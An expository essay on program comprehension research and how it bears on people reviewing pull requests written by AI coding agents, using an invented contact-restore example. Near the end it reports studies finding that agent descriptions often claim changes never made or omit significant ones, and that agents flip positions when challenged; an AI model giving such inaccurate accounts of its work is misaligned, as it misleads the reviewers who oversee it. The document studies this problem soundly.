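# Program comprehension research and the review of code written by AI agents

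## Program comprehension and the review of agent code

Program comprehension is the work of finding out what source code does, how it does it and why, as far as the task in hand requires. Programmers do it every time they fix, extend or check a program, and it is hardest when somebody else wrote the code. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, and for most of that time "somebody else" meant another person. AI coding agents now write a good deal of new code, and the people who decide whether to keep it may have typed none of it. LaToza, in *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs*, expects programming to become less about coding and more about comprehension, and asks how much understanding programmers will still need. (LLMs, large language models, are the systems inside the agents.)

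### Agents, pull requests and reviewers

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task from a person, often in a few sentences of ordinary language, and plans the work and edits the files itself. Copilot cloud agent, from the code-hosting company GitHub, is a typical example. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can explore a project's repository (the store of its files and their history), draw up a plan, change the code and run the automated tests. It works on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version alone. A session can last up to 59 minutes, and nobody has to watch. An AI assistant inside a programmer's editor works with the programmer in real time, so the programmer sees the code arrive piece by piece, whereas a person using an agent may see nothing between the prompt and the finished change.

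That change usually arrives as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. It comes with a description, a discussion page, the results of automated checks and a diff. The diff shows only the lines the change adds or removes, with a little of the surrounding text. Reviewers don't see the rest of the program unless they look for it.

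In code review, people check a change before it is merged. *Code Review Comprehension* (Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025) describes modern review as informal and tool-based, with each reviewer reading when they choose. Reviewers look for defects and better solutions, and they learn what their colleagues are doing. Understanding the change is the skill they need most and find hardest.

An agent's pull request can have two kinds of human reader. The requester prompted the agent and then checks its output. An outside reviewer had no part in producing the change and first sees it in the pull request. GitHub's rules treat the requester much like an author. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that in a repository that requires approvals, the requester's own approval does not count and another reviewer must approve. In a repository without that requirement, the requester may be the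 only person who reads the code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found in public GitHub data that the developer who invoked the agent was the only examiner of 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the author was the only examiner of 21.5% of human-written ones. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

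Raw counts of reviews can mislead too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity, and found that 61% had no recorded review. Much of that figure is due to which projects are in the sample. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, 29% of the agent ones and 35% of the human ones had no review, and people took part in reviewing about three in ten of either kind. But about a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were commands to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2% on human ones.

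Someone may have read the code even if the review record is blank, since a requester can read it in an editor and merge it without commenting. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) adds that submitters are more likely to merge their own pull requests when an agent wrote the code. An approval also no longer always means that a person read the code. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option that lets projects allow an AI reviewer to approve changes.

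### The comparison with maintenance

A maintainer who inherits a program has to understand it well enough to change it, often after its authors have left. The reviewer of agent code must likewise understand code they didn't write. If the comparison holds, decades of findings about maintainers can be used to predict how reviewers will behave. It fits an outside reviewer better than the person who requested the code, who knows at least what it was meant to achieve. The jobs also differ, because a maintainer has to make a change work, while a reviewer has to judge a change that already exists.

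A small invented case gives an idea of the difficulty. A program keeps a list of contacts. Its Delete command does not erase a contact's record. It marks the record as deleted and adds one to a change counter. Somebody asks an agent for a Restore command that brings deleted contacts back. The agent finds Delete, models the new command on it and opens a pull request. In simplified notation the diff looks like this, with a plus sign before each new line:

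```
  delete(record):
      record.deleted = true
      change_counter = change_counter + 1

+ restore(record):
+     record.deleted = false
+     change_counter = change_counter + 1
```

Restore removes the mark that Delete sets, and it copies the counter line. No code in the diff reads the counter, so a reviewer who reads only the diff knows that the number goes up but not what it is for.

### What counts as understanding

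Whether that reviewer has understood Restore depends on what understanding means, and for a long time the field had no agreed answer. In most experiments, comprehension was simply whatever the task happened to measure. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, proposed a definition: the "intentional act and degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code". (Wyrich says "source code" because researchers now also use "program comprehension" for work on things like diagrams and documentation.)

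Under this definition, understanding comes in degrees. Wyrich judges the degree by comparing the reader's mental model, or internal picture of the program, with the program itself, in light of what the reader is trying to do. The reader does not always need a complete picture. Someone who only wants to know whether Restore brings a contact back needs to read just one line of it. A reviewer deciding whether to merge it must also know whether a restore should move the counter, which they cannot learn from the diff alone.

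Wyrich also separates what code does from what it should do and from what its author intended. The diff is enough to work out what Restore does. A reviewer can learn what it should do from the request, if they have seen it, and perhaps from the pull request's description. Nothing in the added code explains why the counter line is there.

Program comprehension research began with theories of how programmers think and small laboratory experiments to test them. Wyrich's history of the field opens in 1978, with an essay in which Ruven Brooks described understanding a program as gradually refining guesses about it. Nearly all the concepts still in use date from the 1980s, when some of the work also moved closer to maintenance. For a 1987 paper, Stanley Letovsky used video recordings of six professional developers who talked aloud while adding a feature to a project. In the 2010s, researchers studied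 comprehension in practice, and one team observed and interviewed 28 professionals and surveyed 1,477 more. Others used brain scanners to study programmers. Researchers turned to code review late. Gonçalves and colleagues, who built on Letovsky's model, call their study the first observational study of how reviewers think.

### How researchers measure it

Nobody can observe understanding directly. Researchers set a task and infer the understanding from the result, and every task lets something slip through.

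In a recall task, participants study a piece of code and then write down what they remember of it. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) traces the method to the finding that expert chess players easily memorise meaningful positions but not random arrangements of the pieces. Memory seems to depend on meaning, and an early experiment by Ben Shneiderman found that people who recalled a program better were also better at modifying it. However, a person can recite lines without understanding their purpose, or forget the exact lines and still know what they achieved. The method is also limited to programs of 20 or 30 lines, and it is unlike anything programmers do at work.

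Asking participants about the code is far more common than asking them to recall it. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) surveyed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. Participants answered comprehension questions in 33 of them, predicted a program's output in 26 and summarised the code in 22; only seven used recall. Predictions are easy to mark, but a participant can get them right by stepping through the instructions one at a time, without understanding what the code is for. A reviewer could correctly say that deleting and then restoring a contact adds two to the counter, and have no idea whether it should. Feitelson counts prediction as a test of comprehension only when participants answer without the code in front of them. Summaries come closer to testing whether participants understand the code's purpose, but they need a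 marking scheme and several judges.

Finding planted errors is the task most like review. Feitelson repeats an old distinction between errors of commission, where the code is wrong, and errors of omission, where something is missing. A reader can notice an omission only if they already have some idea of what the code is meant to do. Other errors can be found by a quick scan, with hardly any understanding. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, used this task to compare how well people understood code they had written, generated or never seen. The task was identical in all three cases and easy to mark. Their planted errors altered existing code, for instance by shifting a number by one or reversing a condition. A good score on such a test is therefore evidence that a reader can spot a wrong line, but much weaker evidence that they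 would notice a missing one.

Other experiments ask participants to fix or extend the program, as maintainers do. Wyrich and colleagues object that such tasks measure problem-solving as well as comprehension, so either could cause a failure. Success is also ambiguous because, as Feitelson warns, participants take shortcuts and understand only as much as the task requires. Someone could write Restore by copying Delete almost line for line without learning what the counter was for. And if the experimenter names the function to change, participants skip searching for it, which is part of the job in a large system.

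Think-aloud studies record how people read code instead of scoring their comprehension. Gonçalves and colleagues had ten experienced reviewers talk while they worked through 25 reviews from their own queues, and interviewed them after each one. Researchers can use this method to learn where a reader goes first or what makes a reader give up on a file, but not whether the reader understood the code correctly. Being watched may also change how people read. One participant was highly aware of the observer and may have reviewed more thoroughly than usual. Most of the participants had been recommended as great reviewers, so novices may work quite differently.

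These measures mostly do not agree with each other. Wyrich reports that the few studies to compare common measures overwhelmingly found no correlation between them. Even within a single experiment, speed and accuracy can give different results. Feitelson cites an experiment on loops, the instructions that make a program repeat a step. Loops that counted down took readers slightly longer, while loops with an unusual start or end caused more mistakes. A claim that some feature of code "helps comprehension" therefore depends on the measure used, and may not hold under another.

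### The habits of the older experiments

The 95 experiments that Wyrich and colleagues surveyed differ greatly from a reviewer's everyday work. The median experiment had 34 participants. In just over half of the experiments every participant was a student, and only nine used professionals alone. Researchers often wrote the code themselves, and only three experiments used proprietary code from industry. The code samples were short. One experiment used samples of 3 to 24 lines, and another team argued that 50 to 100 lines was ideal. In 15 experiments the researchers forced participants to read line by line, for example by disguising names and removing comments. By contrast, the changes that Gonçalves and colleagues watched people review ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines, in projects the reviewers mostly knew well. An effect found in the experiments may well have the same direction in everyday review,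 but there is little reason to expect it to be the same size.

Two gaps in the 95 experiments matter for code review. None of the experiments examined how understanding code affects anything else, so they provide no evidence for the natural assumption that a reviewer who understands a change better will make a better decision about it. Oertel and colleagues searched the same survey for experiments that measured how well people understood their own code and found none. In one study, programmers brought code they had written, but the study tested a method of improving code. The older experiments therefore have no authors' scores to compare with the many scores from people reading someone else's program.

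## What a reader's mental model of code contains

Wyrich judges understanding by how well a reader's mental model fits the program, so the model's contents matter. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) defines a mental model as an "internal, working representation of the software under consideration". It exists only in the reader's head, and two people can form different models from the same code, comments and manuals.

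A reader's general knowledge is also separate from the mental model. A programmer who opens the contacts program already knows the programming language and has probably met other programs that mark records as deleted instead of erasing them, but none of that knowledge is about this program. Von Mayrhauser and Vans describe comprehension as matching what programmers already know with what they find in the software, and the mental model is the set of matches so far. It may be incomplete, and it may also be wrong, because programmers continue matching only until they believe they understand the code.

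Not all researchers use the term this strictly. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a systematic review, found poorly defined constructs across the field and called for studies of programmers working with modern practices and tools. The classic studies of mental models all used code that people wrote, so applying their findings to code written by agents is an inference.

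### Goals, code and the links between them

Letovsky divided the mental model into three layers. The specification layer holds the program's goals. The implementation layer holds the data structures and the actions the program performs on them. The annotation layer sits between these two and links each goal to the code that achieves it.

For the Restore change, the specification layer contains the goal that a user can bring back a deleted contact. The implementation layer contains two actions, clearing the deleted mark and incrementing the change counter. A reader can easily link the first action to the goal, but the second has no obvious goal. The reader assumes it has a purpose but can't say what it is. Letovsky called an unresolved link like this a dangling purpose.

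Readers try to fill such gaps by guessing. Letovsky's paper, *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987), describes professional programmers asking themselves questions about the code and conjecturing answers. He distinguished three kinds of conjecture:

- A *why* conjecture is about the purpose of a function or a design choice. Perhaps the counter is there so that the program can tell users how much they have changed.
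- A *how* conjecture is about the way the program reaches a goal. If deleted contacts don't show up in searches, the search probably skips every record with the deleted mark.
- A *what* conjecture is about what kind of thing something is. The counter might be a tally of edits, or it might be a version number.

Some conjectures are wild guesses and others are close to certain.

Letovsky also argued that the hard part is linking a program's overall goals to its individual lines. Programmers can usually pick up the goals from names and documentation, and they can work out what a single line does by reading it. In a related experiment, reported in *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) asked 20 professionals and 20 students who had just finished a first programming course to study a 135-line program for 15 minutes. The researchers then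 took the program away and asked questions.

The two groups did about equally well on the program's main goals. The professionals mentioned 6.15 of seven points on average and the students 5.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were also close when asked what very simple bits of code did, such as a line that increments a counter. But when Fix and colleagues asked which goals two particular procedures served, the professionals scored 5.2 out of seven and the students only 2.8. This fits Letovsky's argument well, but it isn't a pure test, because the students were also much worse at explaining how the procedures worked, and everyone answered from memory.

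### What happened with the counter line

The Restore example is a simplified version of a real task. *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986) describes how the six developers Letovsky videotaped approached it. They had 90 minutes to add a restore command to a 300-line program that managed personnel records, and three of them finished.

One participant used the delete routine as a template for the new one. He didn't understand the line that adds one to the counter, so he looked up the variable in the documentation, which described it as the number of changes made to the database during the session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied the line.

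The answer was in the main routine, which he was not looking at. In the simplified notation it would be something like this:

```
  at end of session:
      if change_counter is not 0:
          save all contacts to file
```

The program counts changes to determine whether it needs to save. Letovsky and Soloway conclude that restoring a contact should lower the counter, because it undoes a change. If a user deletes a contact and then restores it, the data are the same as before, but the copied line leaves the counter at two, so the program rewrites the file unnecessarily.

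That's a small waste, but the case is useful because the participant knew so much. He could see what the line did, and he knew from the documentation what the variable held. Letovsky and Soloway call this the variable's role, as distinct from its goal, which is the reason for keeping the number. The documentation left out the goal, and without it he couldn't tell whether to add or subtract.

Another line in the delete routine caused more visible trouble. It set to zero a variable that normally held the position of the current record. The line's effect was easy to see, but four of the six participants openly questioned its purpose, with remarks like "Why did they do that?" One was confused enough to follow the variable through the program until he found that the line stopped the search routine from reusing the record the user had just deleted. A more experienced participant immediately reasoned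 that a deleted record ought to have a zero, because the documentation gave zero as the value for "no such record". His explanation was plausible but wrong, and as a result his version of the program sometimes ran an unnecessary search.

One participant had linked the line to the wrong goal, so he no longer had a dangling purpose, meaning code he couldn't connect to a goal. A plausible but wrong link feels the same to a reader as a correct one. The two participants who showed no reaction may have understood the line or may not have wondered about it, and the recordings don't show which.

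### The program model and the situation model

The psychologist Nancy Pennington divided the reader's knowledge in another way, into a program model and a situation model. The program model represents the code's control flow, which is the order in which instructions run and the conditions under which they do. The situation model represents what the program does in the world it deals with. Von Mayrhauser and Vans give the example of a line that subtracts `sold` from `pcboards`. The program model represents this line as a subtraction, and the situation model represents it as a drop in a shop's stock of circuit boards.

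*Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) reports two studies of whether experienced programmers organise a program in memory by control flow or by purpose. Pennington expected them to organise it by purpose.

In her first study, 80 professional programmers each read eight pieces of code, 15 lines long, which she had adapted from programs in use at Chicago-area computer installations. Half worked in the language COBOL and half in FORTRAN. They studied each piece for four and a half minutes in total, with breaks for yes-or-no questions that they answered without the code. This is how often they were wrong, with examples reworded from a piece of code that averages customers' orders:

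| What the question was about | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Does the total start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow | Does the program count the last record in the file? | 21% |
| Data flow (which values affect which) | Does the number of clients affect the average for active clients? | 28% |
| State (what is true at a given moment) | At the exit, does this variable have a known value? | 30% |
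| Function (what the code is for) | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

Guessing would give 50% errors, so the readers had learned something about function, but considerably less than about the individual steps. The high error rate for function came largely from the COBOL programmers. The FORTRAN programmers did better on function than on data flow or state. Pennington thought they had got further in the time available, though the statistical support for this was weak.

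A memory test also supported the view that programmers organise code in memory by control flow. After reading the code, participants saw single lines and had to say whether each had been in it. People recognise an item faster just after seeing another that is close to it in memory. Participants recognised a line about a tenth of a second faster after a line from the same control-flow block than after a line from elsewhere in the code that served the same purpose. The advantage was more than twice as large among the quarter with the best comprehension scores, so organising code by control flow was not just a habit of weak readers.

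For her second study, Pennington brought back 40 programmers from the top and bottom quarters of the first. She gave them a 200-line program that an engineering firm used to track the space for cables in a building. They studied it for 45 minutes, wrote a summary and answered questions. They were given 30 minutes to modify the program and then answered more questions.

After the study period, participants again scored higher on control flow than on function. In their summaries, 57% of the statements described procedure, for example that the program reads one file and compares it with another, and only 13% described function. The statements about function were mostly about cables and space rather than files and searches. After working on the modification, participants scored higher on function and data flow than on control flow.

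Pennington explained this with an idea from research on ordinary reading. Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch had proposed that people form one representation of a text and another of what the text is about. She proposed that the programmers had built a program model first and a situation model later, but called this explanation speculative. Everyone who modified the program also spent longer with it, so either the task or the extra time could have caused the shift. She thought the task was the more likely cause, because the shift was stronger in the half of the group who had to talk aloud while they worked.

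If modifying code is what gave Pennington's programmers a better grasp of its function, reviewers may miss that benefit, because they usually read a change without modifying anything. None of her participants reviewed code, though, and a reviewer looking for a particular fault also has a task that could direct their attention to function.

Pennington's second study suggests that experienced people can miss a lot. After 45 minutes, even the stronger group got about 40% of the answers wrong, once corrected for lucky guesses. Unlike reviewers, they could not look at the code while answering, so the figure is a poor guide to how many mistakes a reviewer would make. Pennington was more concerned about overconfidence. She had not measured it, but from watching the people who talked aloud, she suspected that some were very sure of things they had got wrong.

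### Tracing Restore without understanding it

Suppose a reviewer can trace both new lines of the Restore change but can't say why the counter line is there. Their program model of those lines is complete. They also have much of the situation model, because they know that a contact comes back when the user asks for it.

The reviewer doesn't know whether the counter's value affects what the program does at the end of a session. In Pennington's terms, this is a question about data flow, and it has the same form as the data-flow questions in her experiments. To answer it, a reader has to connect lines in separate blocks of code, which she found programmers did late in the process or failed to do.

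Letovsky's layers describe the gap more exactly. A reviewer might know from using the program that it saves contacts only when something has changed, which is a goal and belongs in the specification layer. They might also know that Restore increases the counter but never connect the two facts. Under Pennington's distinction, a reader can follow the steps without knowing their purpose. Letovsky's layers add the case of a reader who knows both but misses that the steps serve that purpose.

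### What the diff and the description leave out

The reviewer gets part of the implementation layer from the diff. The end-of-session check is also part of that layer, but it isn't in the diff because the agent didn't change it.

The goals have to come from the request or from the pull request's description, which the agent may have written. Tests can also help. *Code Beacons and the Cognitive Anchors of Code Comprehension* says, citing Gonçalves and colleagues, that tests set out a program's goals before the reader gets to the code. A test might check that a deleted contact reappears when the user restores it, but it would pass whether the counter went up, went down or stayed the same.

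That leaves the links. The agent might describe its change like this: "Adds a Restore command that makes deleted contacts available again. Records each restore as a change, consistent with Delete." The first sentence is a goal, and the reviewer can check it against the line that clears the mark. The second gives only the counter's role, though it sounds like an explanation of the counter line. The maintainer in 1986 found nearly the same information in the documentation, and a reviewer could easily respond as he did.

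An agent that had read the end-of-session check could write a better description by mentioning that the program uses the counter to decide whether to save. The reviewer would then have a proposed link and would know where to look. But until they open the other part of the program, the agent's explanation is a why conjecture. It may save them the work of thinking of the link, but they still have to check it.

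The link connects code in the diff to code that the change did not touch. This would also be true if a person had written Restore, but a reviewer can often ask a human author what they had in mind when they copied the line.

### Small programs and thinking aloud

Readers of a large program can't study all of it, so they may not build the same kind of model as the participants in these studies. Letovsky's participants worked on about 300 lines of code and Pennington's on 200 at most, while commercial software can run to millions. When von Mayrhauser and Vans surveyed the field in 1995, they found only one experiment on the elements of comprehension that used a program of more than 40,000 lines.

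The strategies programmers use to understand code may depend on the program's size. In *Comprehension of 'Large' Programs in the Context of a Program Maintenance Task* (1987), experienced computer scientists added features to a telephone switching system of about 9,000 lines. Their strategies "varied somewhat" from those researchers had reported for much smaller programs.

Another problem with Letovsky's work is that it relies on what people say while they think. Letovsky and Soloway admitted that such studies take so long to analyse that they nearly always have few participants, who may be unusual, and that the results are hard to quantify. Talking can also change the comprehension being studied, as it seems to have done in Pennington's second experiment. This criticism applies less to her main results, which come from answers and reaction times, and to those of Fix and colleagues, who used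 written questions.

Von Mayrhauser and Vans answered the objection about size by observing maintainers at work on large systems. For *Program Understanding Behavior During Debugging of Large Scale Software*, they watched four professionals deal with real bugs in software of at least 40,000 lines, usually for about two hours each. The four belonged to a group of 11 maintainers whom Vans (1996) followed through several kinds of task in *A Multi-level Code Comprehension Model For Large Scale Software*. Vans accepted that studying realistic work meant giving up experimental control.

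The maintainers did use both of Pennington's models. They also drew on a third, the domain model, which consists of what a person knows about that type of software, such as how operating systems generally manage memory. They moved back and forth among the three. Von Mayrhauser and Vans argue that nobody could build a full program model of such a large system before thinking about what it does, because it would be too much to hold in mind. A maintainer builds a bit of the program model, works out what that bit means, and moves on. (How readers choose between starting from the code and starting from its purpose is the subject of the next section.)

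How much the maintainers used the domain model seemed to depend heavily on what they already knew. One knew the programming language well but was new to the subject, communication protocols, and only 13% of his recorded actions involved the domain model. Two others knew their subject but had little or no experience of the code, and about a third of their actions involved the domain model. The fourth knew both the subject and the code, and about half of his actions did. These figures can only suggest a pattern, because they come from four people who differed in several ways at once. If the pattern holds for review, an outside reviewer who is new to a project's subject will spend most of their effort on what the lines do, and will have less to go on when judging whether the lines belong there.

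These observations are a fair answer to the claim that the models apply only to toy programs. They don't do much to answer the other half of the objection, because the maintainers were also thinking aloud. The researchers sorted the maintainers' statements into categories taken from the three models, and they had chosen most of those categories in advance, so it is not very surprising that they found all three models.

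Size may be less of a problem for review than for maintenance. Participants in Pennington's first study read 15-line pieces of larger programs without seeing the rest, much as a reviewer reads a short diff. But she chose pieces that made sense by themselves, which the counter line in Restore does not, so a reviewer may have more trouble working out what such a change is for than her participants had with those pieces.

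## Reading from purpose to code and from code to purpose

In top-down reading, a programmer guesses what a piece of code is for and then looks for lines that confirm the guess. In bottom-up reading, they start with individual lines and group them until they can work out the purpose. A reviewer of the Restore change reads top-down if they take its purpose from the agent's description and then check the diff, and bottom-up if they go straight to the new lines. Most programmers do some of each, but the direction affects which mistakes they are likely to notice.

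### Starting from a guess

Ruven Brooks set out the main theory of top-down reading in 1983. He saw programming as a chain of translations. For example, a shop that wants to keep enough goods in stock needs accounting rules, the rules become arithmetic, and the arithmetic becomes statements in a programming language. To understand the finished program, a reader has to reconstruct those translations.

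*Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) describes how Brooks thought readers work from purpose to code. They begin with a primary hypothesis, a general guess about what the whole program does, which the program's name is often enough to suggest. From this they derive subsidiary hypotheses about what the program must contain if the guess is right, and refine them until one is specific enough to check against visible details in the code, which Brooks called beacons (covered in the next section). If the details are there, readers link those lines to the hypothesis, treat them as explained and return to an unchecked hypothesis. Which hypotheses they pursue depends on their task. Someone fixing the layout of a report may never think about how the program calculates the figures.

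A hypothesis can fail in three ways, which von Mayrhauser and Vans summarise:

- The reader can't find any code that confirms it.
- One piece of code fits several different hypotheses, and the reader gets confused.
- There is code that the reader can't explain.

Brooks expected readers to be slow to give up a hypothesis. Tiemens gives the example of a program that prints numbers in ascending order. A reader will assume that it sorts them, and will probably keep assuming so even if they can't immediately find any sorting code. People can rarely think of many other explanations for the behaviour, so they tend to reinterpret the code to fit the one they have.

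Brooks had little evidence for this beyond observing himself. Lakhotia (1993), in *Analysis of experiences with modifying computer programs*, found that the theory fitted his own work on other people's large programs, which is also self-observation. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, have better evidence. They asked 12 experienced programmers to think aloud while modifying a 636-line program that formats text. The programmers worked mainly top-down. One saw a routine called `putfoot`, which prints page footers, and correctly guessed that there was also a `puthead`. Koenemann and Robertson saw only two cases of a programmer tracing the code's execution in detail. The programmers read bottom-up when they had no good hypothesis, or when they reached code they had to change or wanted to copy.

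The conditions favoured top-down reading because the participants had read a summary of the program, knew what change they had to make and could guess a lot from the names of routines. Reviewers often have similar help. But a diff consists of changed code, which these programmers did read closely, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers would read a diff top-down.

### Starting from the lines

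Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, described bottom-up reading, starting from the limits of short-term memory. It holds only about seven items at a time, an estimate they took from the psychologist George Miller, so nobody can hold a whole program in it line by line. But an item can be a chunk, a group of things that a person treats as one. Readers recognise what several statements do together and remember that instead of the statements. They then combine chunks into larger chunks until they understand the whole program.

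Von Mayrhauser and Vans describe operating system code that takes a job from a queue, starts it, watches the time and removes the job when its turn is over. A reader who recognises the pattern can label this code "scheduler" and later combine it with other chunks under the label "process management". Recognising the pattern takes more than knowing the programming language. Shneiderman and Mayer point out that a programmer may understand the details without seeing the overall pattern, or see the pattern without understanding all the details.

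Chunking works best when a reader can tell what a group of lines does without looking elsewhere. Shneiderman and Mayer argued that jumps between parts of a program make chunking harder, because the reader has to keep shifting attention. A pull request that changes several files might cause similar trouble, though Shneiderman and Mayer did not study code review. Agent pull requests show no sign of being worse than human ones in this respect. In the GitHub data that Pham and Ghaleb (2026) analysed in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, the median agent pull request changed 90 lines in three files, and the median human one changed 88 lines in four.

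Shneiderman and Mayer called their account of comprehension a conjecture. Pennington's experiments later supported it, since the programmers she studied learned the order of the steps before the purpose of the code. Her results seem to conflict with those of Koenemann and Robertson, whose programmers looked for purposes from the start. Readers' prior knowledge may explain much of the difference. *Software Comprehension*, O'Brien's (2003) review of the theories, associates bottom-up reading with programmers who are new to a program's subject and top-down reading with those who know it well enough to have expectations.

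### Changing direction

Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined the two approaches in their integrated model. A reader can start anywhere and change direction at any time. For example, someone reading line by line might notice a loop that swaps pairs of values, recognise it as a sign of sorting, and switch to top-down reading to look for the other things a sort would need. If they then run into code they don't recognise, they go back to reading line by line.

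*Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software* (Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo, 1999) reports that four maintainers debugging large systems switched between the program, situation and domain models 562 times in 1,485 actions, or more than once for every three actions. They moved up from the code to say what a group of lines achieved, and back down to find the lines responsible for something. The exact count depends on how the researchers classified each remark, but the maintainers clearly didn't stick to one direction.

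In opportunistic reading, a programmer reads in whichever direction seems likely to teach them most at that moment. O'Brien notes that Letovsky called programmers "opportunistic processors" for this reason. Vans and colleagues also use "opportunistic" for reading only the parts of a program that a task seems to require. The two senses are different, since someone could read every line and still change direction constantly.

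The same sessions cast doubt on Brooks's view that readers cling to their hypotheses. Of the 206 hypotheses the maintainers voiced, they confirmed 83, rejected 30 and abandoned 93. The last figure may be too high, because it includes any hypothesis a maintainer never mentioned again, and they may have settled some of those silently. Vans and colleagues also examined two of the maintainers closely and found that both abandoned hypotheses less readily in areas they didn't know well. Brooks's view may therefore be more accurate for readers working in unfamiliar areas.

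Only nine of the 206 hypotheses were about why the code was as it was. The rest were about what something was or how it worked. Vans and colleagues found this worrying, because a programmer who fixes a bug without knowing the reason for a design may damage the program. The number may also be low because finding a bug rarely requires knowing the reason, though a reviewer judging Restore's counter line does need to know it.

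### Restore in both directions

Suppose a reviewer reads the first sentence of the agent's description, "Adds a Restore command that makes deleted contacts available again", and stops to think about what such a command would need before opening the diff. Their hypotheses might look like this:

```
Users can bring back a deleted contact
    The user can find and select a deleted contact
    Restore removes the deleted mark
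    Restore reverses anything else that Delete did
```

Restore clears the mark, as the reviewer expected, but the diff has no code for selecting a deleted contact. If the program's search skips deleted contacts, users may have no way to choose the one they want back. The code might already exist elsewhere, or the agent might have forgotten it, so the reviewer has reason to check. The reviewer also has reason to question the counter. Delete adds one to it, so Restore should presumably subtract one, but it adds one too.

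Now suppose the reviewer takes all their hypotheses from the description, which claims that deleted contacts become available again and that the program records each restore as a change. The diff's two lines match these claims one to one, so none of Brooks's three kinds of failure occurs, and the reviewer approves the change without considering which contacts the code selects or which way the counter moves. If the description had left out the second claim, the counter line would at least have stood out as code without an explanation.

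A bottom-up reader starts with the two new lines and might group them as "clear the mark and count a change". Delete is just above, so they may notice that Restore reverses one of its lines and repeats the other, which could lead them to ask why, whatever the description claims. The answer is in the end-of-session check, which the diff doesn't show. Letovsky and Soloway warned that a maintainer's understanding can go wrong when it rests on "purely local clues", and a reader who looks only at the diff has only those clues. The reader might also label the whole command "Delete in reverse" and stop thinking about its individual lines. They are unlikely to wonder how users select a deleted contact, because no line in the diff deals with it.

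Top-down readers should be more likely to overlook code that does something extra or slightly different from what they expect. Bottom-up readers should be more likely to overlook omissions, and code that works but doesn't do what the requester asked for. These are inferences from the theories, and none of the experiments described above tested them on reviewers.

### When the agent supplies the hypothesis

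An agent's description gives the reviewer a primary hypothesis and usually several subsidiary ones, so top-down reading takes very little effort. But these hypotheses come from the system whose work the reviewer is supposed to check. If an agent misunderstands a request, its code and its description may share the misunderstanding, in which case the code will confirm the description even though both are wrong.

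Human authors can make the same mistake, but a reviewer can ask them about it. Practitioners in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) complained that agents didn't explain why they had chosen a solution, what they had assumed or what the alternatives were. They also said that an agent sounds very sure of its solution but may reverse its position completely when a user challenges it. If a reviewer questions the counter line and the agent immediately apologizes, the reviewer still can't tell whether the line is wrong.

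The source of the hypothesis probably matters more for an outside reviewer than for the requester. The requester knew what they wanted before the agent wrote anything, so they can compare the code with their own expectations. An outside reviewer may have only the description, unless the pull request includes the original request. If people hold on to hypotheses longer in areas they don't know well, an outside reviewer who is new to the project's subject may be the least likely to question what the agent wrote. None of the studies above tested this, but as a precaution, reviewers could read the request and decide what the change should contain before reading the description.

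Once the programmers in Koenemann and Robertson's experiment had a general idea of the program, they mostly read the code and turned to the descriptions of individual routines when they were stuck. Many said they had had bad experiences with useless documentation. A reviewer on GitHub normally sees the description before the diff, so they would have to make a deliberate effort to work this way.

A description can help a reviewer who checks each of its claims against particular lines and then reads the lines that no claim covers, so starting with a hypothesis isn't a weakness in itself.

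### How well agents' descriptions match their code

Few agent pull requests have obviously wrong descriptions. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) classed 406 of 23,247 agent pull requests (1.7%) as having descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

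These figures are rough because the researchers used an automatic score. The score compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code, and checks whether the change includes the kinds of file the description mentions and whether the wording suits the type of task. When they tested it on 600 hand-labelled pull requests, about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were not real, and it missed nearly half of the real ones. It also cannot detect a description that mentions the right files but gives the wrong reason for a change, so the Restore description would easily pass.

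Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or placeholder text. A top-down reader should catch a false claim, since they will look for the code and not find it. They could easily miss a change the description leaves out, because they would find it only if they kept reading after confirming everything the agent mentioned. These are again inferences, since the researchers studied the pull requests and not how anyone read them.

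Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments, so their lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers noticed the mismatches. More than half of the mismatched pull requests came from Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and for markers such as "WIP" (work in progress), so many of these pull requests may have been unfinished work that nobody would have merged anyway. The difference in acceptance remained when the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but those controls don't separate unfinished work from work that an agent described badly.

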